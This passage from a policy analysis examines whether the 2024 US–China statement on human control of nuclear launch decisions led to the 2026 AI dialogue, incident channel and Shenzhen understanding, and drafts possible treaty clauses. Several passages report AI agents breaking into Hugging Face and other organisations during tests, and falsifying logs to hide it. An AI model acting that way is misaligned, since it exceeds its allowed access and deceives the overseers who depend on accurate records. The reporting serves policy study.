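In the same announcement, the White House presented the leaders' general words on AI safety as "building on a candid and constructive dialogue on AI", a reference to Geneva, but it did not link the nuclear sentence to Geneva. Governments cite earlier steps when they want to show progress, so later statements are worth checking for references to Lima.

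### Eighteen months without a second step

Biden left office 65 days after the Lima meeting. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the statement had been "a breaking of the seal" and that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they "didn't seem particularly interested". In the spring of 2025 the two governments raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100 per cent. By May 2026 little further cooperation on AI had followed the Lima statement, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*.

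The change of president explains much of this gap. A defender of the stepping-stone claim could reply that the statement was never fairly tested, because the administration that negotiated it left office within ten weeks. This is partly true, but the dialogue had already stalled under Biden, with no second round in the six months between Geneva and Lima.

The older agreements survived changes of leader better than the Biden–Xi statement on human control. The hotline outlasted Kennedy and the naval rules outlasted Nixon, and both had people whose job was to maintain them. Biden and Xi set up no office, meeting or equipment to support their statement, so Trump's officials could take no action on it without having to cancel anything.

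### Beijing in May and Washington in September

In the spring of 2026 Trump's officials became interested in talks after all. The Los Angeles Times reported on 11 May that they had quietly discussed reviving the plan for an emergency channel. The reason was alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. A senior official said the White House wanted a channel for AI like those it had with China in other fields, but had not decided on its form. Sullivan said the administration's attitude had changed "in the past few weeks".

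Trump visited Beijing that week. Neither government's account of the summit explicitly mentioned the technology disputes between them, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Bessent was the first to announce an AI dialogue. On 19 May Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments on this issue", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He added that the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance. His statement did not mention nuclear weapons or the Lima commitment.

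Four months later, on 20 September, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met a team led by the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. The Americans proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents that threatened national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). China's commerce ministry later confirmed that its senior trade negotiators had held their first talks with the United States on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development under*.

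Before the summit in Washington on 24 September, Trump ruled out anything stronger. He wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed (Los Angeles Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*, 2026). Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to ensure that AI's development "is always under human control". The Chinese account of the talks raised the prospect of continued dialogue and joint efforts to prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

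The next day the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, without giving an opening date, and promised another high-level exchange by November. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

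Lawmakers and AI executives had urged Trump to seek a safety framework, and he got a promise of a channel instead. This partly fits the objection that channels substitute for limits, but Trump had already refused to negotiate limits, so the channel probably did not replace any.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent described the result on CNBC the next day. "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes," he said, using the administration's term for AI, short for "super intelligence". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve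 humans, Bessent says*.

These two versions would restrict the armed forces quite differently. If a general orders an attack using drones that choose their own targets, the general has complied with the second version because a human launched the operation. The first version forbids this because the drones make military decisions without a human. Both versions also use "involved", which is weaker than the Lima text's "control". An officer who approves every recommendation a computer makes is involved in the decision but might not control it.

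The Chinese wording is less specific. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control". This does not mention military decisions. Xi had already told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI must always be under human control, according to Xinhua (2026), and he repeated it in Washington in September. Xinhua's line therefore does not confirm Bessent's account.

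Trump's own account was also vague. He told NBC that both sides thought at least some minimal limits were a good thing but had not discussed definitions (張 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). On 20 November he spoke of "joint guardrails". The White House had not answered a request for more detail when Frudd (2026) published *Bessent*. Frudd also notes that on 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. The two policies are compatible if human involvement means only that a person launches the operation.

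Trump, Xi and Putin, who all command nuclear weapons, had an obvious opportunity to repeat the Lima commitment when they met later that day. In the last of the four short points in the official text, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), they repeat the Reagan–Gorbachev declaration of 1985 and promise a dialogue on nuclear risks. The text does not mention AI, possibly because Russia had not joined the Lima statement. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) reports that the promised dialogue has no venue or agenda.

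In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the separate AI exchange promised for that month to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). By 17 November, shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, the exchange had not taken place, and no public statement had explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Washington might count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange, but it was hardly the technical discussion Bessent had described. In his reported remarks about Shenzhen, made on 20 November, he did not mention a completed round of AI talks.

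Trump and Xi planned to meet again in December at the Miami summit of the G20, a group of large economies, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Any AI agreement at that meeting was still in the future when the Shenzhen talks ended.

### Who negotiated, and what they cited

| Step | American officials | Chinese officials | Reference to the Lima statement |
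|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | National Security Council and State Department | Foreign ministry | Took place before Lima |
| Human-control statement, November 2024 | Sullivan | Probably Wang Yi | |
| AI dialogue, May 2026 | Bessent announced it | Foreign ministry confirmed it | None in Guo's statement |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | Bessent and Greer | He Lifeng's trade team | None reported |
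| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Trump; Bessent announced it | Xi | None in Bessent's reported remarks |

The American negotiators were a new team from a different part of the government. Sullivan and his staff had handled AI as a question of national security, while Bessent and Greer took it up alongside tariffs. On the Chinese side, the vice premier in charge of trade talks became the main contact. If experience from the 2024 negotiation had helped in 2026, we would expect some officials to have worked on both.

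The obvious exceptions are Xi and Wang, who was still foreign minister in 2026. Xi could have carried the idea of human control from Lima to Washington and Shenzhen. But China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi presented in October 2023, thirteen months before the Lima statement, already called for AI to always remain under human control. He could have used the same words in 2026 even if he had never agreed to the nuclear commitment.

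Officials in both capitals may have used the 2024 Lima text in private even though nobody cited it in public. Trump rarely credits Biden with anything, and a Chinese official who wanted a good summit had reason to avoid praising Biden's work. Still, the standard applied to the Cold War cases requires some trace of influence in the people involved, the wording or the procedure. The only possible trace so far is the general subject of the Shenzhen understanding.

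### The rival causes

The AI dialogue came out of the same meetings that eased the trade war, so it relied on the same trade officials. In October 2025, Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in South Korea, under which China suspended some export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. At the May summit, the two governments also agreed to set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment to manage disputes. One contribution to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* calls the boards an attempt to avoid "surprise attacks" and doubts that they will necessarily increase trust.

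Better relations may also explain why export controls disrupted the AI talks less in 2026 than in 2024, when they dominated the discussion at Geneva. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, but Trump and Xi still discussed AI.

The thaw alone does not explain the timing, because more than six months passed between the October truce and the agreement to talk about AI. In the meantime, Mythos had caused alarm, which the Los Angeles Times reported just before the Beijing summit. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai also attributes the opening to both countries recognizing that the most advanced models carry risks that need governing.

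The best-known incidents became public too late to explain the May agreement. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to VOA, citing Reuters. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Some of those breaches dated back to April, but Anthropic had not announced them when Trump went to Beijing.

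These break-ins better explain the kind of channel the two sides chose. In May the White House wanted a channel but could not describe it. By September the Americans had a specific proposal for alerts about AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. He said each government would first need its own companies to report such incidents, and would then have to agree with the other on when to send an alert. Beijing had a practical reason to want these alerts, since the agents that had broken out so far came from American companies.

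The order of events allows a rough comparison. From January to October 2025, the two governments had a statement on human control but no thaw in relations or shared alarm, and no AI talks followed. From November 2025 to March 2026, they had the statement and a thaw but still did not agree to talk. They agreed on a dialogue within weeks of the alarm over Mythos. Because the statement was in place throughout, it cannot explain the timing of the talks. It could have been a necessary condition, but one pair of countries over two years is too little evidence to establish that.

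Suppose a small obstacle, such as an unresolved disagreement over translation, had kept the nuclear sentence out of the Lima announcement. Trump would still have gone to Beijing in May 2026, and Bessent and He would still have had Mythos and the July break-ins to discuss. They would almost certainly have agreed on the dialogue, and very probably on the channel, since the idea for one had already emerged at Woodside.

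The Shenzhen understanding is harder to judge. If Bessent's account is right, it extends the Lima idea from nuclear weapons to major military operations, as the stepping-stone claim would predict. After accepting human control over the use of nuclear weapons, Xi may have found it easier to accept some human involvement in other military decisions. But Xi's general phrase about human control, Bessent's vague wording and both armies' wish to keep officers in charge are enough to explain what Bessent announced. On present evidence, the 2026 agreements are better explained by a common cause, in which a thaw made talks possible and AI incidents gave the two sides something to talk about.

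### What would settle it

A published Chinese text on Shenzhen would be the most useful new evidence. If Beijing confirmed a commitment on military decisions and described it as building on the 2024 statement, that would be the first direct support from this case for the stepping-stone claim. A text that repeated only Xi's general phrase would suggest Bessent read more into the conversation than Xi intended.

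Bessent's briefing notes for Shenzhen and any papers Sullivan's staff handed to their successors would show whether negotiators considered the 2024 Lima wording. On the Chinese side, a list of He's September delegation would show whether it included anyone who had worked on that text. The rules for the incident channel will also matter. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both leaders. If negotiators wrote that into the rules and used the Lima sentence to justify it, the Lima statement would have contributed something that Mythos and the trade talks did not.

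The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, which offers a test of the common-cause explanation. If the truce collapsed and the AI dialogue stopped with it, that would be strong evidence that both had depended on the thaw. If the dialogue continued, as the naval reviews did after 1979, that would show that AI talks can survive a bad year in relations. It would not show that the Lima statement had led to the talks, because the incident channel and the habit of meeting could sustain them without it.

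## Whether US–China AI talks should start with nuclear command

InfoCom reported that the two governments set their next AI dialogue for 27 November 2026, with He Lifeng and Bessent's trade teams again in charge. Neither man oversees nuclear forces, so starting the talks with nuclear command would mean changing the negotiators as well as the agenda.

### Building on the nuclear sentence

Sullivan (2026) argues in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the human-control statement was hard to reach, even though hardly anyone wants a machine to launch nuclear weapons. He writes that nothing is "low-hanging fruit" with Beijing. Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar wording in multilateral bodies, so China had to depart from Russia's position to agree with the United States. In his view, the statement proved that the two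 countries can manage a danger together while they compete. He wants senior officials to build on it with regular talks about other AI risks, such as terrorists' use of models and military systems that start a conflict by accident.

The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises a more detailed plan from Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. He would extend the nuclear consensus to Britain, France and Russia, take it to the United Nations, and add working rules for assessing and controlling risk. Sun thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic, so the United States and China would have to agree on red lines.

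Widening the commitment to more countries would add less than it seems to. Britain and France adopted their own versions of the American commitment in 2022, according to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, so Russia is the obvious gap among the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. The United Nations route has little chance under Trump, who opposed global AI rules in front of the leaders at Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Deepening the commitment would require agreement only between Washington and Beijing.

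Talks could also expand from nuclear weapons to other military uses of AI. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025), researchers at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, recommended an official dialogue on those other uses. All these plans have the advantage that the two governments own the systems in question and have already agreed on a sentence about them.

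### Starting somewhere else

McGuire approves of the 2024 pledge but does not expect it to lead to further agreements. He calls nuclear weapons "likely a class of one" because he sees no other military capability for which Washington and Beijing would willingly give up AI's advantages. In his view, Beijing would treat a more demanding agreement as arms control, since it would limit China's own AI development. He would hold narrow safety talks while tightening export controls until the American lead, which he put at eight months in spring 2026, grew to eighteen months or two years. He thinks China would then want limits on American models and would fear getting caught if it cheated.

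His account of the pledge is more convincing than his remedy. Soviet leaders accepted missile limits after roughly catching up with the United States. A Chinese government two years behind in AI might well welcome limits on American models, but Washington would have little reason to offer any.

One advantage of starting with AI incidents is that they are already happening. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, proposed an agreement modelled on the 1963 hotline and the 1971 accidents agreement. It could set up a new line or commit the two sides to discuss AI on existing ones, and it could also include notice of large training runs and new military systems that use AI. In one of his scenarios, an American drone loses touch with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell China that the drone's actions are unintended. In another, an AI system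 from a third country starts accumulating money on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure.

Two years later, the researcher Christopher LaRoche could cite real incidents. OpenAI had admitted that its agents broke into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If agents got into sensitive American or Chinese systems, LaRoche wrote, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not attacking. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him and the investor Stephen Wu, who asks what counts as an incident. It could be a stolen model, a break-in or a market crash, and each would need different people on the hotline.

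The other weakness, which Ruhl admits, is that China often leaves calls unanswered. He also cites a success from 2020, when General Mark Milley, the top American officer, reportedly reassured a Chinese counterpart who feared an American attack. Ruhl's 1971 precedent is weaker support for his case, because that agreement grew out of the missile talks rather than leading to them.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, written for the Brookings Institution, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander (2026) propose that the two governments share information instead of negotiating. Each would tell the other how it tests models for dangerous abilities and how it tries to control them, and neither would make its own precautions depend on the other's. Red lines could come later, once some trust had returned. MacCarthy and Schonander see the 2024 sentence as an example of this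 approach, because each side had its own reasons to keep humans in charge and the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The dialogue as announced is close to their proposal, since Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes its purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

The R Street Institute goes further and would sign no agreement. In its essay on the 1922 naval treaty, it points out that by the time Japan withdrew, the other navies had spent years designing fleets around limits that Japan no longer accepted. Governments could measure a battleship's tonnage, but nobody has a comparable measure for an AI system. Neither side can cheat if there is no agreement to break. The Cold War offers some support for cooperating without one, because American scientists told Soviet colleagues about ways to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons even though no treaty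 required it.

An exchange still needs the right people. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the disappointing 2024 Geneva meeting on a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials, but the Chinese delegation's instructions may have mattered more than its membership. Camp and Bachman list China's ministries of science and of industry and its internet regulator among the participants, so the delegation had access to technical knowledge. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants both sides to share incident reports and testing methods, but says China would not join an assessment system that Washington alone had defined.

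Ge, writing in 2016 about the Cold War rather than AI, would begin outside military affairs because he thinks trade agreements can help unblock stalled security talks. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, similarly told Ng that farm trade was a fairly easy place to start at the Shenzhen summit and that results there can build trust. Events since 2025 fit this advice, as the trade truce came before the AI dialogue. But AI talks held within a trade channel can collapse if the trade truce does.

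### What the disagreement turns on

Sullivan and the Brookings writers seem to disagree about whether the 2024 pledge required any sacrifice. They can both be right, because the pledge hurt Beijing's relations with Moscow but did not require it to give up any military capability. It was useful for Washington to learn that China would accept an American proposal that its closest partner disliked, but Washington did not learn whether China would keep a promise that hurt its interests. Beijing learned even less about the United States, which had adopted the policy two years earlier. A rival learns more from a pledge that obliges a government to keep doing something visible and slightly inconvenient, such as sending officers to a meeting in a year when relations are bad.

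The early evidence favours McGuire on whether the pledge carries over to capabilities that both sides want. In November 2023 the United States proposed a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and 55 countries endorsed it. Camp and Bachman report that China declined. A year later, China accepted the single sentence on nuclear weapons. Bessent's account of Shenzhen would be the first counterexample. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding is in no written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

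Bessent's wording also leaves open whether a commander must confirm each strike, a question raised in Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Confirming each one would remove much of the reason to buy autonomous weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so it can decide faster than its opponents.

A leader who refuses to let a machine launch nuclear weapons is also protecting his own authority. The same motive could lead him to keep control over decisions to start a war or to release software into a rival's nuclear networks. It does not extend to warship guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles because a person would be too slow. Nuclear launch is therefore probably not the only decision this motive would keep in human hands, but the motive does not apply to most of what armies want AI for.

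The last dispute is over attention. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* observes that AI and nuclear weapons already get a lot of attention in well-funded university research, at the United Nations and at US–China summits. Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, notes that most people think first of leaders letting a machine decide on nuclear war (Ford 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*), the danger Biden and Xi addressed. Another summit statement on that danger would let both governments claim progress on AI while the incident channel still had no staff or rules.

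Finding time at the working level is less of a problem. There is no sign that the small groups working on accidents and the hotline in 1971 slowed the missile talks. Defence officials from both countries already meet in a working group on crisis communication, so they could take up nuclear command without using any of Bessent and He's time. Keeping the subjects apart would also protect the AI dialogue. If AI talks had depended on the nuclear talks that Beijing suspended in 2024, they could have stopped too.

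### The statement beside the hotline and the naval rules

| Feature | Hotline, 1963 | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Human-control statement, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A problem that both sides' operators already had | Yes: slow and confusing messages in the Cuban crisis | Yes: collisions, mock attacks, close passes | No known case of AI nearly causing a launch |
| Named people responsible | Operators at each end | Naval attachés; admirals who led the reviews | None |
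| A procedure | Languages, encryption, prompt delivery to the leader | Signals, radio warnings, incident reports | None |
| A regular review | None, but hourly test messages | Every year | None |
| Compliance the other side can see | Yes: messages arrive or they don't | Yes: ships watch each other | No |
| Survival when relations sour | Yes: leaders used it in 1967, 1971 and 1979 | Yes: reviews continued after 1979 and in 1983 | Neither side is known to have withdrawn it, but there is nothing to suspend |

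A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that, as far as anyone knew, the 2024 statement still stood because Trump had not rescinded it. But it survives only in a weak sense, because it had no office or meeting for Trump to cancel.

The first row matters most for choosing a starting point. Messengers and captains had suffered from the problems that the two Cold War agreements addressed, so they had their own reasons to make the agreements work. AI incidents pass this test, but the sentence on nuclear command does not. Gaps in the later rows are easier to fix, because negotiators can add an office or a meeting to almost any promise. Even with all six features, they should expect only limited results. The naval agreement had all six, and the one later agreement that clearly borrowed from it was another set of rules on conduct.

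### A working version of the 2024 sentence

What would it take to turn the sentence into something a next step could rest on? The draft wording below is invented for illustration.

Drafters would first have to define "the decision to use nuclear weapons". On the narrowest reading, it covers only the leader's approval, so software could detect the attack, pick the targets, recommend a reply and send out the order without breaking the pledge. The American promise of 2022 also covers "informing and executing" the decision. A middle version might read, "The decision begins when officials report a suspected attack or a proposed use to the national leader, and ends when launch crews have confirmed the order." The 1971 accidents agreement is a precedent for defining the result but not the method, since each side promised to maintain safeguards of its own choosing. Washington would resist any wording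 on who may act if the president is dead. Beijing would resist describing how its Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, reaches a decision. It would also probably ask for an American promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which China has made and the United States has always refused.

"Human control" requires more than a person's presence, which is all that Bessent's word "involved" guarantees. A clause could read, "A person is in control who can examine the evidence behind a computer's recommendation, can reject it, and must act before any weapon is launched." The last condition rules out a system that fires unless somebody stops it. The two navies' failure to agree on fixed distances is a reason to leave out numbers, such as a minimum time for the leader to think. A missile from a nearby submarine could also arrive before that time ran out. Both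 militaries would dislike the condition about evidence, because it would oblige them to buy software whose conclusions an officer can check. It is still worth insisting on, because Liao fears that commanders under pressure will simply follow the machine.

Early warning is the hardest part of nuclear command to address. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. Petrov had no authority over any weapon, so a pledge that covered only the leader's decision would not have required a human in his role.

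Some made-up figures illustrate what such a check is worth. Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm in ten years and detects 99 per cent of real attacks, and that the chance of a real attack on any day is one in ten million. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is

0.99 × 10⁻⁷ / (0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 1/3650) ≈ 0.00036,

or about one in 2,800. Now add a second sensor of another type, such as a radar, with the same error rates. If it also sounds the alarm that day, the chance rises to about 57 per cent. This works only if the two systems fail independently. If one AI model interprets both, a single flaw in the model can set off both alarms, and the second tells the officers almost nothing.

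A sensible rule would therefore let AI sort warning data but require people to confirm an attack from two types of sensor, without relying on one model for both. US–Soviet experience suggests that this is too much for a first agreement. In 1971 the two governments agreed to notify each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, but they set no rules on how to design those systems. A first US–China agreement could likewise require each side to notify the other whenever a false alarm had led it to raise the readiness of its nuclear forces. Washington would hate to reveal a weakness. Beijing would probably resist harder, because secrecy helps to protect its smaller arsenal and the Pentagon believes that China is preparing to launch on warning, before incoming missiles land.

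Naming contacts would be easier. Washington could name the State Department's risk reduction centre, which has exchanged notices with Moscow since 1988, and Beijing could name the defence ministry staff who handle the 2008 telephone link. Chinese officers would resist any duty to explain an event before the party's leaders had settled their line, as in 2001. The agreement could require only an acknowledgement within an hour that a message had arrived, which would commit neither side to a position. Regular test messages, as on the 1963 hotline, would let each side check that the other was complying. American officials might object that an acknowledgement is worth little in a crisis, but Austin did not get even that in 2023.

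An annual review has the strongest support in the US–Soviet record, since the naval reviews continued through several years of poor relations. The US–China maritime talks are a closer model, and at the November session in Shanghai officers also chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times. A nuclear review would have few incidents to discuss. Xiao Qian, a colleague of Sun's, has suggested that the two countries run parallel exercises on AI risks, and delegates could work through the same invented false alarm and compare how their people would check it. Washington would worry that the review would become another forum for complaints about Taiwan and chips, so it would want a closed list of topics. Beijing would worry that the review was a disguised inspection, and using an invented scenario would ease that concern. Like the naval rules, the agreement should renew automatically unless one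 side gives notice.

Agreements that name the next subject for talks have a poor record. The committee on fixed distances and the Himalayan troop ceilings both came to nothing. The 1963 test ban committed its parties to seek an end to all tests, but both superpowers went on testing underground for more than 25 years. A next subject has a better chance if officials on both sides will need it soon. The most likely one combines nuclear command and AI incidents: "If either side learns that an AI system from its territory has entered the other's nuclear command networks without orders, it will stop the system and notify the other at once." The rule on jamming in the 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities is a close precedent. The clause covers only unordered intrusions because intelligence agencies in both capitals would refuse to give up spying on those networks. That leaves a loophole,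 because a government caught spying could blame a runaway AI agent.

How Washington described such a clause would matter as much as its wording. Ge concludes from the end of the Cold War that Gorbachev conceded too much and weakened the Soviet Union's position as a superpower. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists say the same about Soviet concessions in arms control. If American officials presented the clause as the first step towards limits, Beijing would have a good reason to refuse it. The clause could instead be included as a safety measure in the action plan for "strategic stability" that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to draw up.

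### Where the analogy fails

American satellites could count Soviet missile silos, and captains could see what the other side's ships were doing, but nobody outside a command centre can tell whether an officer or a program made a judgement. Even the full commitment above would leave each government relying mostly on the other's description of itself. Limits on AI in general would be harder still to verify. Sullivan points out that the line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons is fairly clear and international inspectors have long experience of policing it, while a single AI model can help with both medical research and an attack. A partial answer is to track the chips that companies need to train large models, as inspectors track enriched uranium. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) discusses this idea. However, tracking chips would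 not reveal what a small, already trained model was doing inside a headquarters.

Private companies also complicate AI talks. Every warship covered by the 1972 agreement had a captain who answered to one of the two governments, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to a company, and no official had ordered the attack. McNamara adds that companies with large sums at stake may shape the advice governments get on safety. Still, Washington has more power over its developers than this comparison suggests. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its newest models, and the company responded by withdrawing the public one, as MacCarthy and Schonander recount. Beijing's problem is that Chinese companies release most of their models for anyone to download and modify, and no government can recall a copy. Private control matters much less for nuclear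 command, which both governments run themselves, although contractors write some of the software.

Third parties could also use AI against both countries. US–Soviet arms control dealt mainly with what each country could do to the other, while Bessent has described the AI talks as a way to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. The hotline and the naval rules are poor guides to that goal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better one, because the superpowers cooperated on it to keep a dangerous technology from others while they went on competing. But it took years to negotiate, and AI models would be harder to keep from others because a file is much easier to copy than a bomb.

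The largest difference between nuclear and AI talks may be how fast the technology changes. Sullivan writes that negotiators in the nuclear age basically knew what they were dealing with, even as warheads and missiles improved. McGuire says that AI models' hacking abilities are doubling every four months. Nobody can measure that precisely, but at that rate they would have grown more than twentyfold in the 18 months between Moscow's acceptance of naval talks and the signing of the 1972 agreement. The single sentence agreed in 2024 took over a year to negotiate. Equipment for nuclear command changes more slowly because armed forces are careful about replacing it, so an agreement on nuclear command would stay useful for longer than one on the models themselves. In a wider agreement, negotiators would do better to specify what a person must be able to see and refuse than to name particular systems,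 and an annual review might be too slow.
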